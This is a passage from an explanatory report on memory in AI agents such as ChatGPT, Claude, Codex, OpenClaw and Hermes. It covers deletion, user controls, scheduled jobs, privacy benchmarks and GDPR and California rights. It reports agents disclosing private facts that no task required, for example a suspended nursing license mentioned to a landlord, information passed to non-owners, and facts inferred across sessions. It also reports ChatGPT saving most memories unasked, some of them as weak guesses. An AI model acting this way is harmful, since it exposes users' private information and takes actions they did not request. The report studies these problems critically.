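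Suppose the manager told ChatGPT in March about the detailed reports, and it saved a memory. If she deletes only that memory, ChatGPT can still draw on the March chat when it is allowed to reference her chat history.

### What deletion does in Codex

Codex offers several ways to delete memories, but OpenAI doesn't explain them all in one place. Vaughan describes a command, `/m_drop`, that removes a memory matching a search phrase, and another that wipes the whole memory. The May 2026 version of OpenAI's page on memories mentions neither. OpenAI's *Chronicle*, which covers an optional feature that builds memories from images of the user's screen, tells users to delete the relevant file or remove the passage by hand, but advises against adding anything manually.

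Codex already tracks some dependencies. *Self-improvement*, an independent analysis of agent software, reports that when Codex consolidates memory, it checks which summaries of past threads still exist. It deletes any memory that depended only on a missing summary, and if a memory had other sources too, it removes only the part that came from the missing one. This is close to what the manager needs for the budget table, which should be kept if finance asked for it in another thread.

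But this process starts from the source, so if she deletes the finished memory and leaves the summary of the March thread, a later consolidation could write the preference back. She would do better to delete the summary and let Codex remove what depended on it.

A full reset has a similar gap. *Codex memories 三个选项的长期记忆实现*, a Chinese-language guide to the memory settings, says that "Reset all memories" clears the memory database and folders, including those for Chronicle. The reset keeps existing threads and leaves the memory feature on, so Codex could learn the same preference again from an old thread that still qualifies for extraction. OpenAI lets users stop an individual thread from contributing to future memories, so the manager should do that for the March thread before the reset.

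She could also delete the thread. OpenAI's *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app* tells users to archive a chat first and then delete it from the settings page. But in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Codex Cloud needs real deletion, not just archive, for developer session history*, a user found that the archive offered only a button to restore a chat.

These accounts mostly describe the first version of Codex's memory, and the version that became the default for new profiles in October 2026 may handle deletion differently.

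### What remains in the weights

OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models when the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. It doesn't do this by default for business, enterprise and education customers. Codex memories can also contribute to training once they enter a session, if the user's settings allow it.

Deleting a memory file removes specific text, and the user can open the folder to confirm that it is gone. Training on a chat spreads its influence over billions of numbers in the model, and no one can pick out those that hold one user's preference. Retraining the model without the chat would remove its influence but would cost far too much for a single request. Cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, are meant to remove the influence from the finished model, but it is hard to confirm that they have removed the information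 rather than just made the model less likely to repeat it. Turning off the setting that allows training on chats doesn't change a model the company has already trained.

This hardly matters for the manager's reports, because her preference for detail is a tiny part of the training data and a plain instruction in the prompt will easily outweigh it. It matters more for a password or a medical detail, because a model can memorize a rare piece of text and repeat it to someone else.

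### What a complete reversal would take

A user who deletes an entry may want the agent to stop following it or may want the information gone, and a delete button alone doesn't distinguish between the two. If the manager has only changed her mind, the agent should keep a record that she withdrew the old preference. That record can stop the agent from learning the preference again from the March chat, and it helps if she wants long reports again in September. If she wants to erase private information, as she may have a legal right to do, the agent should delete the record too, because it is another copy of that information.

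To reverse her report preference, the agent would replace the old entry with the five-line rule and link the two. It would mark the March chat and its summaries as outdated on this point, so that no background process uses them as new evidence. Then it would keep the derived memories that have independent support and ask her about the doubtful ones. It would also have to update the report-writing skill and the prompt for the Monday job, and stop using the old reports as models.

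The agent can do this reliably only if it recorded what each entry was based on when it wrote the entry. If it didn't note in March that the budget table entry came from her preference for detail, it would have to guess by June. It also needs to record these links for skills, scheduled jobs and files, which PACMI's test didn't cover.

An empty search result doesn't show that the reversal worked. To check, the manager could start a new session and ask for a report without mentioning its length, then run the Monday job by hand. A developer could also give the same tasks to a second agent that had never stored the preference. If the first agent writes longer reports than the second, at least one item listed in the table at the start of this section has survived the deletion.

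## Can users see and control what is stored and scheduled?

The manager has to find her old preference before she can undo it. Suppose she opens her agent's memory and reads "Prefers detailed weekly reports". The entry doesn't mention the March chat it came from, and she can't tell whether it was the reason Monday's report was two pages long. A product can show users what it has stored without explaining why it stored an entry or when it used one. Even a product that shows all of this can make entries hard to change.

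The table compares five products on these four points, as their developers documented them between May and November 2026.

| Product | What it has stored | Why it stored it | When it affected an answer | How to change or stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary that may omit things | No reason given; some answers link to past chats | A list of sources under some answers, possibly incomplete | Correct the summary, delete memories or open a temporary chat |
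| Claude | A list of topics, each in a short file | A notice for sensitive topics only | Links to past chats it searched | Edit or delete a topic, pause or reset memory |
| Codex | Files in a local folder | Supporting evidence from earlier threads, in the same folder | No display in the user guide | Switches for each thread; OpenAI advises against relying on hand edits |
| OpenClaw | Text files in the workspace | A record of the latest tracked change | Long-term notes load into every session, so any of them may have | Edit the files |
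| Hermes | Two short text files and a timeline | A timeline of what it learned, and optional previews of changes | Both files load into every session, so any entry may have | Edit or delete entries, or require approval before saving |

### How complete is the view?

ChatGPT's summary is the least complete of these views. OpenAI says the summary may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuited to a summary, or from sources ChatGPT doesn't show individually. ChatGPT may therefore still be drawing on the March chat even if the manager finds nothing about reports in the summary. Some users can switch back to the older list of separate memories, which may include search and a version history.

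Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says that everything Claude remembers appears under Topics in the settings. Claude updates the files there during a chat, so a user can check a new entry right away. Claude's answers can still include details that aren't under Topics if it searches past chats, which is a separate feature with its own switch.

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the owner of a business account can't read or edit an employee's memories but can turn memory off for the whole organization, which immediately deletes everyone's memories.

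### Did memory change this answer?

When ChatGPT uses personal context, it may list sources below the answer, such as a past chat, a saved memory or an email from a connected account. The user can open a source and mark it as relevant or not relevant. OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor, so memory may have influenced an answer even if no sources are listed.

In September 2025, Willison preferred Claude's approach because Claude looked up past chats through tool calls that the user could see, whereas ChatGPT inserted details from earlier conversations automatically. Claude still shows its searches and links to the chats it used. But it has since started using saved topics as well, and Anthropic doesn't describe similar links for those.

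Hermes puts all its notes into every session, so the user can find out exactly which entries the model was given. That still doesn't show which entry, if any, made a report long.

Repeating the request without memory is the most direct way to find out. In ChatGPT, the manager can open a temporary chat and select "Unpersonalized" before she starts, since she can't change the setting afterward. Claude has a switch that turns off memory for a single chat, and Codex can run a thread without existing memories. If the report is half a page without memory and two pages with it, the cause is probably in memory. She should try each version a few times, because a model's answers vary in length anyway.

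Finding out where an entry came from is harder. Codex keeps supporting evidence beside its memories, so a user can compare an entry with the earlier work behind it. OpenClaw records where a memory file's content came from, but keeps only the latest tracked change. If a change in March led OpenClaw to quarantine a file and a later session changed the file again, the record can name the later session rather than the March change.

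### Readable files and real control

Users can open Codex's memory files in a text editor, but a hand edit may not last. If the programmer adds "in production code" to the entry "Never use `unwrap()`", the background process that maintains the file may restore the old version the next time it merges its notes, because it works from summaries of earlier threads that still lack those words. OpenAI suggests reading the files when troubleshooting or before sharing the folder.

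OpenAI's main control for a single thread is the `/memories` command, which works in both the app and the terminal. Users can choose separately whether the thread may use existing memories and whether Codex may learn from it later. A programmer building a throwaway prototype might let Codex use existing memories but stop it from learning habits that would be wrong elsewhere. For an independent code review, the programmer might block existing memories but let Codex learn from the thread. Neither choice changes the general settings or corrects a memory that is already wrong.

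Corrections are also hard to check because Codex updates its memory with a delay. If the programmer looks in the folder an hour after correcting Codex and finds nothing new, the correction may be lost or may not have been processed yet. In Claude, an edited topic applies from the next conversation. In Codex, a rule that must always apply is safer in `AGENTS.md`, where no background model has to extract or reword it.

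Users can directly edit what OpenClaw and Hermes store. In Hermes, the `/journey` command opens a timeline of saved memories and skills, where the user can edit or delete each one. OpenClaw lets manually written notes enter long-term memory without further checks, on the reasoning that anyone who can edit those files already controls the agent's workspace. The user's edits therefore take effect, but so do edits by any program with access to the folder.

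### Who decides what ChatGPT remembers?

The phrase "You're in control" appears five times in OpenAI's documentation on memory, according to *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (Tow Center for Digital Journalism, Columbia Journalism Review, 2026). The article contrasts this claim with an audit of real ChatGPT accounts.

For that audit, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied the ChatGPT histories of 80 regular users, mostly in the United States and Europe. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. They had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it.

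Each time ChatGPT saved a memory, it used an internal tool that left a message in the conversation data. The researchers used these messages to find 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 participants, and traced each memory back to what the user had just written. They then searched the users' messages for wording such as "remember", "note that", "add to memory" and "forget". Only 84 memories, or 4%, followed such a request. The search found no request before ChatGPT created the other 96%.

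The paper's search for set phrases may have missed requests in languages such as Italian or German, because its examples of trigger words are all in English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. It may also have counted people who wrote "save" or "note that" for some other reason. But even if the search missed as many requests as it found, ChatGPT would still have saved about 92% of the memories without being asked.

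OpenAI tells users in its documentation that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked. Memories saved this way can still be wanted and accurate. GPT-4o compared each memory with the user's messages and earlier memories, and rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as having weak support or none. For example, when one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which is a reasonable guess but not something the user had said. Some of the low ratings were unfair because the relevant facts were in uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't access.

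The audit therefore shows that people influenced ChatGPT's memory mostly through what they happened to talk about, and seldom by telling it what to keep. The figures describe the older system, which stored separate entries. The newer summary blends information from many chats, so a researcher could no longer count individual saves in the same way.

### Do people look at their memories?

In the audit, 25 of the 80 participants had asked ChatGPT at least once to save, change or forget something. The number who used memory controls may be higher, since the search could miss requests and some people may have gone to the settings instead. The audit can't show how often people inspect the list of memories, because conversation data doesn't record whether they open it. Measuring that would require logging visits to the memory page. Researchers could also plant a few wrong entries, with the participants'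 consent, and count how many people notice and correct them.

An episode at Microsoft suggests that people react when they see what a system has concluded about them. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, recalled that his team first planned to let users see and edit their profiles. In his account, which Willison quotes, a user objected to a profile that included "Has narcissistic tendencies", and the team had to hide the profile. This is one executive's recollection, and it doesn't show how many users complained. Hiding the profile spared users the sight of an insulting guess but took away their chance to correct it.

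### Visible schedules, quiet runs

A schedule is easier to inspect than a memory, because a job has a definite time and prompt. In ChatGPT, users can see all active tasks on a single page and pause, edit or delete them, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT keeps creeping toward becoming your AI personal assistant*. Tasks run at most once an hour, and research tasks send an alert only when something has changed. Tasks also pause automatically when the user becomes inactive, which should stop many forgotten jobs that would otherwise run for months but could also stop a task that someone was relying on while away.

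Codex lists every automation and its runs in one pane. The inbox shows only the runs that found something, unless the user changes a filter. Users can also create or change an automation by asking in an ordinary thread. Skills can do this too, so a skill that looks after a code change might set up a recurring check. The pane may therefore contain jobs that the user doesn't remember setting up, so it is worth reviewing occasionally.

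OpenClaw used to hide much more. In July 2026, its heartbeats sent nothing to outside chat apps by default, even when they found something. If the user chose a destination, OpenClaw sent alerts there but not replies that reported nothing. Its own chat window also hid those replies and the heartbeat's prompt, although the transcript could still contain them.

OpenClaw has since turned heartbeats into ordinary scheduled jobs. Its *Heartbeat migration* describes a job called "Proactive check", which setup creates for the main agent and which normally runs every 30 minutes. The user can edit, disable or remove the job, and a deleted job doesn't return after a restart. A check that finds nothing still sends no message, but the agent can record a result without sending one.

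According to OpenClaw's *Manage automations*, users can now open a transcript of each recorded run from the job's history. If OpenClaw deliberately sent nothing, the history gives the reason, and it distinguishes a run that failed from one that finished but couldn't deliver its message. This largely solves the earlier problem that silence could mean either a clean result or a job that never started. But the history won't reveal a problem the agent overlooked unless the user spots it in the transcript.

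OpenClaw keeps the history of completed runs for seven days. A user who returns from a two-week vacation can't use it to check what the agent did in the first week, although files the agent changed that week will still be there.

### Would constant notices wear people out?

The usual objection to more notices and approvals is that people stop reading them. In the audit, the 65 people with memories had about 32 each. If ChatGPT had asked about each memory, it would have asked roughly once every three days over 90 days of use, and less often for people with longer histories.

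Saves came in clusters, however. In the conversations that produced memories, ChatGPT saved something about once every 11 messages, which is often enough for approval requests to annoy people. These figures are averages, so some users would have faced many more requests. Nobody in the audit had to approve anything, so we can use the figures to estimate how many requests there would be, but not how soon people would stop reading them.

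ChatGPT could ask users less often by asking only about guesses. Each person would have faced about seven questions in total if it had asked only about memories that went beyond what the user had said, and about three if it had asked only about those with weak or no support. A second model could identify these memories, although it would miss some bad guesses. In a check of 50 memories, GPT-4o's ratings agreed with those of two human annotators about 94% of the time.

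Existing products already limit what they ask users about in different ways. Claude saves information on sensitive topics only if the user has allowed it to, and then shows a notice each time. Hermes, from Nous Research, saves new entries without approval by default and displays the line "Memory updated". Users can expand that line to show the change itself or turn it off, in which case Hermes keeps saving without telling them. But even on the default setting, Hermes waits for approval before its background review changes or removes an existing entry. Users can therefore stop such a change to an entry they may have relied on, but Hermes can still save a wrong new entry without asking.

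Users can set Hermes to require their approval before every save. In the terminal, it prompts them immediately for saves proposed during the conversation. In chat apps and after background reviews, it queues proposed entries. A single command approves the whole queue, which is convenient but makes it easy to approve entries unread.

When a scheduled OpenClaw job needs permission to run a command, it waits for the user to answer. If the user selects "Always allow", future runs of that job can proceed without asking, and the user can revoke the permission later. If a job runs every half hour and needs the same permission each time, one answer could replace 336 questions a week. That first answer matters a great deal because it also applies to runs the user won't be watching.

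OpenClaw's memory design doesn't let scheduled jobs, heartbeats or sub-agents propose entries for long-term memory, though they can still write files for their tasks. Users therefore have no proposed memories from those runs to review, but the agent also loses any useful lessons the runs might have produced.

For ordinary new entries, a notice that quotes the text and offers an undo button seems better than a request for approval. A user who ignores the notice is no worse off than without it, but one who approves an entry without reading it does some harm, because the software may then treat a model's guess as confirmed by the user.

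## What private information does agent memory expose, and what does the law require?

In one experiment, a language model with a long memory of an invented user wrote to a landlord to negotiate a lease. It mentioned that the state nursing board had suspended the user's license, although the task did not require this.

Memory can expose private information in three ways. The software can collect more than any task needs, the model can infer facts the user never stated, and the agent can disclose a fact in the wrong setting. Collecting too much worsens the other two problems, because the model can draw inferences from each extra entry and the agent can disclose it. In the audit described earlier, ChatGPT saved most of the memories without being asked, and in the *Agents of Chaos* trial, OpenClaw agents disclosed sensitive information to people who weren't their owners.

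### The right fact for the wrong reader

Knowing a user's blood pressure medication is useful to an emergency room, but a financial aid office has no reason to know it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum based her theory of privacy, contextual integrity, on this kind of difference. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) summarizes the theory as saying that privacy means information flows appropriately for the people's roles, the purpose and the norms of the setting. Under this theory, whether a flow is appropriate depends on who shares what information, about whom, with whom and on what terms, rather than on whether the information is classed as public or private.

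An agent's memory makes these norms easy to break. The agent can store what a user said about a divorce, a debt and a diagnosis in the same place, and may draw on it when writing to an employer, a bank or a doctor. A note such as "takes medication for high blood pressure" doesn't include the terms on which the user mentioned it.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models respect such norms. It used ten generated user profiles, each with about 147 facts on subjects such as finance, health and housing, and paired each profile with about 46 writing tasks, such as writing to a loan officer to apply for a loan. The model wrote each message with all of the user's facts in its prompt.

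GPT-5 labeled each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task in three roles: a person very protective of privacy, one who weighs benefits and drawbacks, and one who is mostly unconcerned. The researchers scored only the facts that received the same label in all three roles. On average, a message should have included about 7 facts and left out about 84.

Some of a user's facts are inappropriate to share in certain tasks. The violation score is the share of these facts that the model revealed at least once in such a task, with five attempts at every task. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that a message contained.

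| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69% | 58% |

The violation scores count leaks over more than 200 messages per user, so GPT-5's 25% is the share of these facts that it revealed at least once, not the share of its messages that leaked something. It revealed 0.1% of the facts with one attempt at a single task, 9.6% with one attempt at each of 40 tasks, and 25.1% with five attempts at each. If every fact had been equally likely to leak, five attempts would have revealed about 40% (1 − 0.904⁵). Some facts therefore leak much more readily than others, although which facts leaked still varied between attempts at the same prompt.

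Models often picked the right subject but gave too much detail. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 81.7% of the necessary financial facts, but its violation score for other financial facts was 14.3%.

### Withholding facts and finishing the task

Mireshghallah and colleagues gave GPT-5 three prompts with different levels of caution. The strictest allowed only facts without which the task would be impossible. Stricter prompts reduced violations, but they also made the model leave out more of what the recipient needed. For example, a lender would not approve a loan application that left out the applicant's income.

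The results suggest that this trade-off can be eased, although the researchers call it fundamental. GPT-5 was nearly as complete as Qwen3 32B, with less than half the violations. Letting a Qwen model reason before answering also reduced its violations with almost no loss of completeness, but a general instruction to be careful didn't work.

Storing less also helped. When the researchers kept the necessary facts in memory constant and added more facts that were inappropriate to share, GPT-5's violations rose steadily while its messages stayed just as complete.

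All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the profiles are synthetic. GPT-5 may have had an advantage because it was tested against its own labels. The judge counted a fact as revealed only if the message stated it in full, so hints didn't count. Newer models may leak less, but *Privacy Collapse* (2026), which used the same benchmark, reports that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can make it worse at telling necessary facts from inappropriate ones.

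A product can also ask the user before sharing information with someone else. Since September 14, 2026, ChatGPT has by default used newly connected health data whenever it is relevant, without asking each time. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), it still asks before a sensitive action, such as emailing a training plan based on that data to a running partner. The user is asked when the information is about to leave the setting where they shared it, but this works only if they read the draft.

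### Facts that no session contained

A user asks an agent to note the date of an appointment. In another session, they mention the code they used to book it. Later the agent reads in a public directory that the code stands for a counseling program at a particular clinic. No single record shows that the user is in counseling, but the agent can infer it by combining them, and might mention it in a packing list for the trip.

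Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, built 288 synthetic cases that each spread a sensitive fact over four or five sessions, so that it can be inferred from the whole history but not from any single session. They checked the cases by having models try to recover the fact from each session alone and from all of them together. They then gave the agent an ordinary task that didn't require the fact and told it not to volunteer private information.

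Six memory systems processed the sessions, and a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote the answers. A case counted as a disclosure if at least two of three answers linked the user to the service, the place and the date. The third column below covers only answers for which the model had received all three details.

| What the model received | All three details present | Disclosed, when all were present | Cases with disclosure | Tasks completed |
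|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 0% | – | 0% | 12.8% |
| LangMem | 60.2% | 13.8% | 5.9% | 13.5% |
| MemoryBank | 98.4% | 10.8% | 8.7% | 14.6% |
| Mem0 | 64.8% | 14.1% | 9.4% | 14.6% |
| SimpleMem | 81.5% | 11.8% | 9.4% | 14.2% |
| MemGPT | 100% | 10.8% | 11.1% | 18.1% |
| A-Mem | 100% | 14.4% | 13.9% | 20.1% |
| Full history | 100% | 22.9% | 22.9% | 18.1% |

LangMem had the lowest disclosure rate, mainly because it often failed to give the model one of the three details. When the model received all three, it disclosed the fact about as often with LangMem as with A-Mem. LangMem also completed fewer tasks.

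However, answers didn't have to disclose the sensitive fact to be useful. With every memory system, about 92% or more of the answers that completed the task left it out. Completion rates were low throughout, even with the full history, so the results are weak evidence of how a stronger model would balance usefulness and privacy.

These cases are hard to prevent when the agent saves a record, because a date or a booking code looks harmless until a later record gives it meaning. Filtering out sensitive words doesn't solve this. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues removed the clues that connected the records, such as shared identifiers, but left the service, place and date visible. Removing the clues could change whether the model stated the sensitive fact. A privacy filter would therefore have to check what a set of entries reveals together, ideally just before the agent sends its answer,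 since deleting the entries afterward doesn't undo the disclosure.

### From screenshots to a diary

Codex can also build memories from what the user does outside it. Chronicle, an optional preview for macOS, captured images of the screen and periodically summarized them, but it had no access to the microphone. OpenAI told users to pause it before meetings or when viewing sensitive content.

Chronicle deleted captures older than six hours, but only while it was running, so captures might stay longer if the user closed the app. To write a summary, it sent selected images, text extracted from them and local file paths to OpenAI's servers. OpenAI said it didn't train on the images or keep them after processing unless the law required it to keep them.

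Chronicle's summaries lasted longer than its screen captures. It saved the summaries on the user's computer as unencrypted text files with no expiration date, so a bank balance on the screen at noon could be gone from the captures by evening but remain in a summary for months. Other programs on the computer could read both the captures and the summaries, so a malicious program wouldn't have needed to record the screen itself.

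On August 13, 2026, OpenAI replaced Chronicle with Computer History. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS* that the feature records clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts, app switches and text that macOS makes available to accessibility tools such as screen readers. It takes no screenshots and ignores private browsing. According to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, it is off by default, and users choose which apps and websites to include.

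| | Chronicle | Computer History |
|---|---|---|
| Raw record | Screen images | Actions and on-screen text |
| Time on the computer | 6 hours, while running | 48 hours |
| Raw record readable by other programs | Yes | Only with permission |
| Summaries | Unencrypted files, kept until deleted | Unencrypted files, kept until deleted |
| Where a model writes the summaries | OpenAI's servers | OpenAI's servers |

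Computer History protects the raw record better but keeps it eight times as long. The record is also detailed. Kaspersky's *Dear diary* cites tests by forensic researchers in which two hours of normal use produced about 3,500 logged events, and lists text typed into fields among the recorded data. Vaughan writes in *Computer History* that the feature summarizes typing rather than copying it word for word. The two accounts may describe different stages, since the summaries leave out much of what the raw events contain.

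The summaries remain the weaker point. OpenAI warns that other programs running under the same user account may be able to read them, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT’s new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity*. In the same article, an executive at the security company Malwarebytes warns that the files could give data-stealing malware a guide to a person's workday. Users can delete the last ten minutes, hour or day, or everything, but they first have to notice that something needs deleting.

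The files also include information about people who never turned the feature on. MacStories (2026) printed part of a memory file written while its reviewer was working on an article. Under "important non-obvious context", the file named someone the reviewer had briefly had a chat open with. OpenAI asks users to pause collection during communications unless the people involved have agreed, but the software can't check whether they agreed.

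### Later in Europe

Codex memories weren't available in the European Economic Area, the UK or Switzerland at launch. OpenAI later announced them for all three, along with Chronicle, in a post that TraeAI (2026) reproduces with the date June 16, 2026. Memories are off by default in these regions, according to *Now in Europe*, a copy of the changelog on OpenAI's forum.

Computer History followed the same pattern more quickly, leaving out these regions on August 13 and opening to Pro users there a week later. Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, were unavailable to Pro users in the same regions when they launched on September 29, and OpenAI's release notes through October 30 record no change. The notes don't explain these delays, so the delays aren't evidence that European law forbids such features.

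### Rights over a stored guess

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information that relates to an identifiable person, and the UK has kept much the same rules since leaving the EU. A model's guess about someone can count as personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an exam candidate, the EU's Court of Justice held that opinions and assessments are personal data when their content, purpose or effect links them to a person.

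The manager's entry "Prefers detailed weekly reports" is therefore personal data even if her agent only inferred it. "Include the full budget table" probably is too, as long as it is stored in her profile and determines how the agent treats her. Three articles give her rights over such entries against the organization responsible for them.

| Right | What she can demand | What it means for her agent's memory |
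|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | A copy of her data, with its purposes, recipients and storage period | She should receive inferred and derived entries as well as her own words |
| Rectification (Article 16) | Correction of inaccurate data and completion of incomplete data | The organization should replace the old preference or add what is missing |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Deletion on certain grounds, such as withdrawn consent or data no longer needed | Derived entries about her are covered if the same grounds apply to them |

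The organization normally has a month to respond to an access request. The participants in the ChatGPT audit obtained their histories through the right of access. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* directs users to a privacy portal for such requests and to an export option in the settings.

Article 15 also requires the organization to provide "any available information" about the source of data that didn't come directly from the person. If the software never recorded that the budget table entry came from the manager's preference for detail, the organization may have nothing to tell her. Recording provenance makes this right much more useful, but Article 15 doesn't plainly require software to do so for every memory.

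The right to rectification applies to a stored preference only if the preference is inaccurate. The court said in *Nowak* that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, so a candidate can't use this right to correct wrong exam answers afterward. By the same reasoning, "Prefers detailed weekly reports" became inaccurate in June as a guide to future reports, while "Preferred detailed weekly reports until June" is an accurate record of the past. Marking an entry as superseded could therefore satisfy a request for correction, but not a valid request for erasure.

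The right to erasure has exceptions, such as when the organization needs the data to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. Where the right applies, the organization must remove information about her from summaries and derived entries as well as the visible entry. Article 19 also requires it to tell recipients of the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The technical limits on deletion described earlier don't remove these duties, but they make it harder to prove that the data is gone.

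Article 9 sets stricter rules for inferences about health, religion or sexuality, prohibiting their use without explicit consent or another listed exception. In 2022, the Court of Justice ruled in a Lithuanian case that this protection extends to data that reveals a sensitive fact indirectly, such as a partner's name, which could reveal someone's sexual orientation. The counseling example is harder because the agent's separate records reveal something only in combination. The ruling suggests that a developer can't dismiss these records as harmless just because none mentions counseling, but it doesn't settle when the protection begins.

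### Who is responsible on the user's own computer?

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the person or organization that decides why and how to process data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. The law exempts individuals who process data for purely personal or household purposes, but not companies that process data while providing the tools those individuals use. The table applies these rules to four common arrangements, though contracts and settings can change the result.

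| Arrangement | Likely responsibility |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT memory in a personal account | OpenAI is the controller |
| An agent that an employer provides for work | The employer is the controller, usually with the vendor as processor |
| Codex on a private computer, for a hobby | The user is exempt; OpenAI answers for what reaches its servers |
| OpenClaw with a local model, for private use | The user is exempt, and no company receives the data |

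OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* lists personalizing the user's experience among the company's purposes, which fits the first row. In the third row, if Codex's memory files exist only on the user's disk, an access request to OpenAI may not produce them, and OpenAI can't delete them. The user has to open the folder to read or delete them, which is quicker than a legal request but requires knowing the folder exists.

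Other people are in a weaker position. A friend whose messages end up in the user's Computer History may have no GDPR rights against a user who keeps the file for private purposes. This exemption for private use doesn't apply at work, so a client could ask the company for such records. The company would then need to know what is in memory files on its employees' computers.

The exemption also doesn't cover everything a person does at home. In *Ryneš* (2014), the Court of Justice refused it to a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. An agent that collects information about strangers or publishes it online could fall outside the exemption for similar reasons, though *Ryneš* doesn't settle the question for agents.

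### What regulators have said

European regulators began to address agents in late 2025. Egemenoglu's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI* lists a November 2025 report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, a report by the UK's Information Commissioner dated January 8, 2026, and guidance from the Spanish authority, the AEPD, dated February 18.

The 71-page guidance from Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) covers memory directly. PPC Land's *Spain's data watchdog maps the hidden GDPR risks of agentic AI* notes that it isn't an enforcement ruling. According to Iglesias, in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*, the AEPD says that an agent's use of outside services calls for a specific analysis of who is controller and who is processor. The controller must also design and document the data flows.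 For an agent connected to email, a calendar and a model provider, that means tracing what each service receives.

Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR* mentions dividing memory into compartments as one of the safeguards in the guidance. This applies contextual integrity, since an agent writing to a landlord can't reveal a suspended license stored in a compartment it can't read. But the *CIMemories* results suggest that a compartment for finances wouldn't stop GPT-5 from giving the financial aid office too much financial detail.

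ChatGPT has a similar feature, project-only memory, which keeps a project's conversations separate from the rest of the account. But ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, isn't available in those projects, so users can't protect its work this way.

On July 20, 2026, the French data protection authority and the country's council for AI and digital technology published a note on the same subject. As DPA (2026) summarizes it, persistent memory may affect how several GDPR principles apply, including purpose limitation (using data only for the purpose it was collected for), data minimization (collecting no more than necessary) and storage limitation (keeping it no longer than necessary). Saving a remark because it might be useful someday is hard to reconcile with all three. *The French National Data Protection Authority and the AI and Digital Council* (Martin, Coulouvrat and Helloco,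 2026) describes the note as exploratory, so it is better read as a list of open problems than as a set of rules.

### A narrower right in California

The closest US equivalent, the California Consumer Privacy Act, gives state residents the right to see, correct and delete personal information that larger businesses hold about them. The Act's definition of personal information expressly includes inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone's preferences. In 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that the right to see one's data covers inferences that a business generates itself.

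The right to deletion is narrower, because it covers only information that the business collected *from* the consumer. If the manager lived in California, she could ask to see and correct a preference that a covered company had inferred about her. She could also demand that the company delete the chat the preference came from, but her right to have the preference itself deleted would be less certain.
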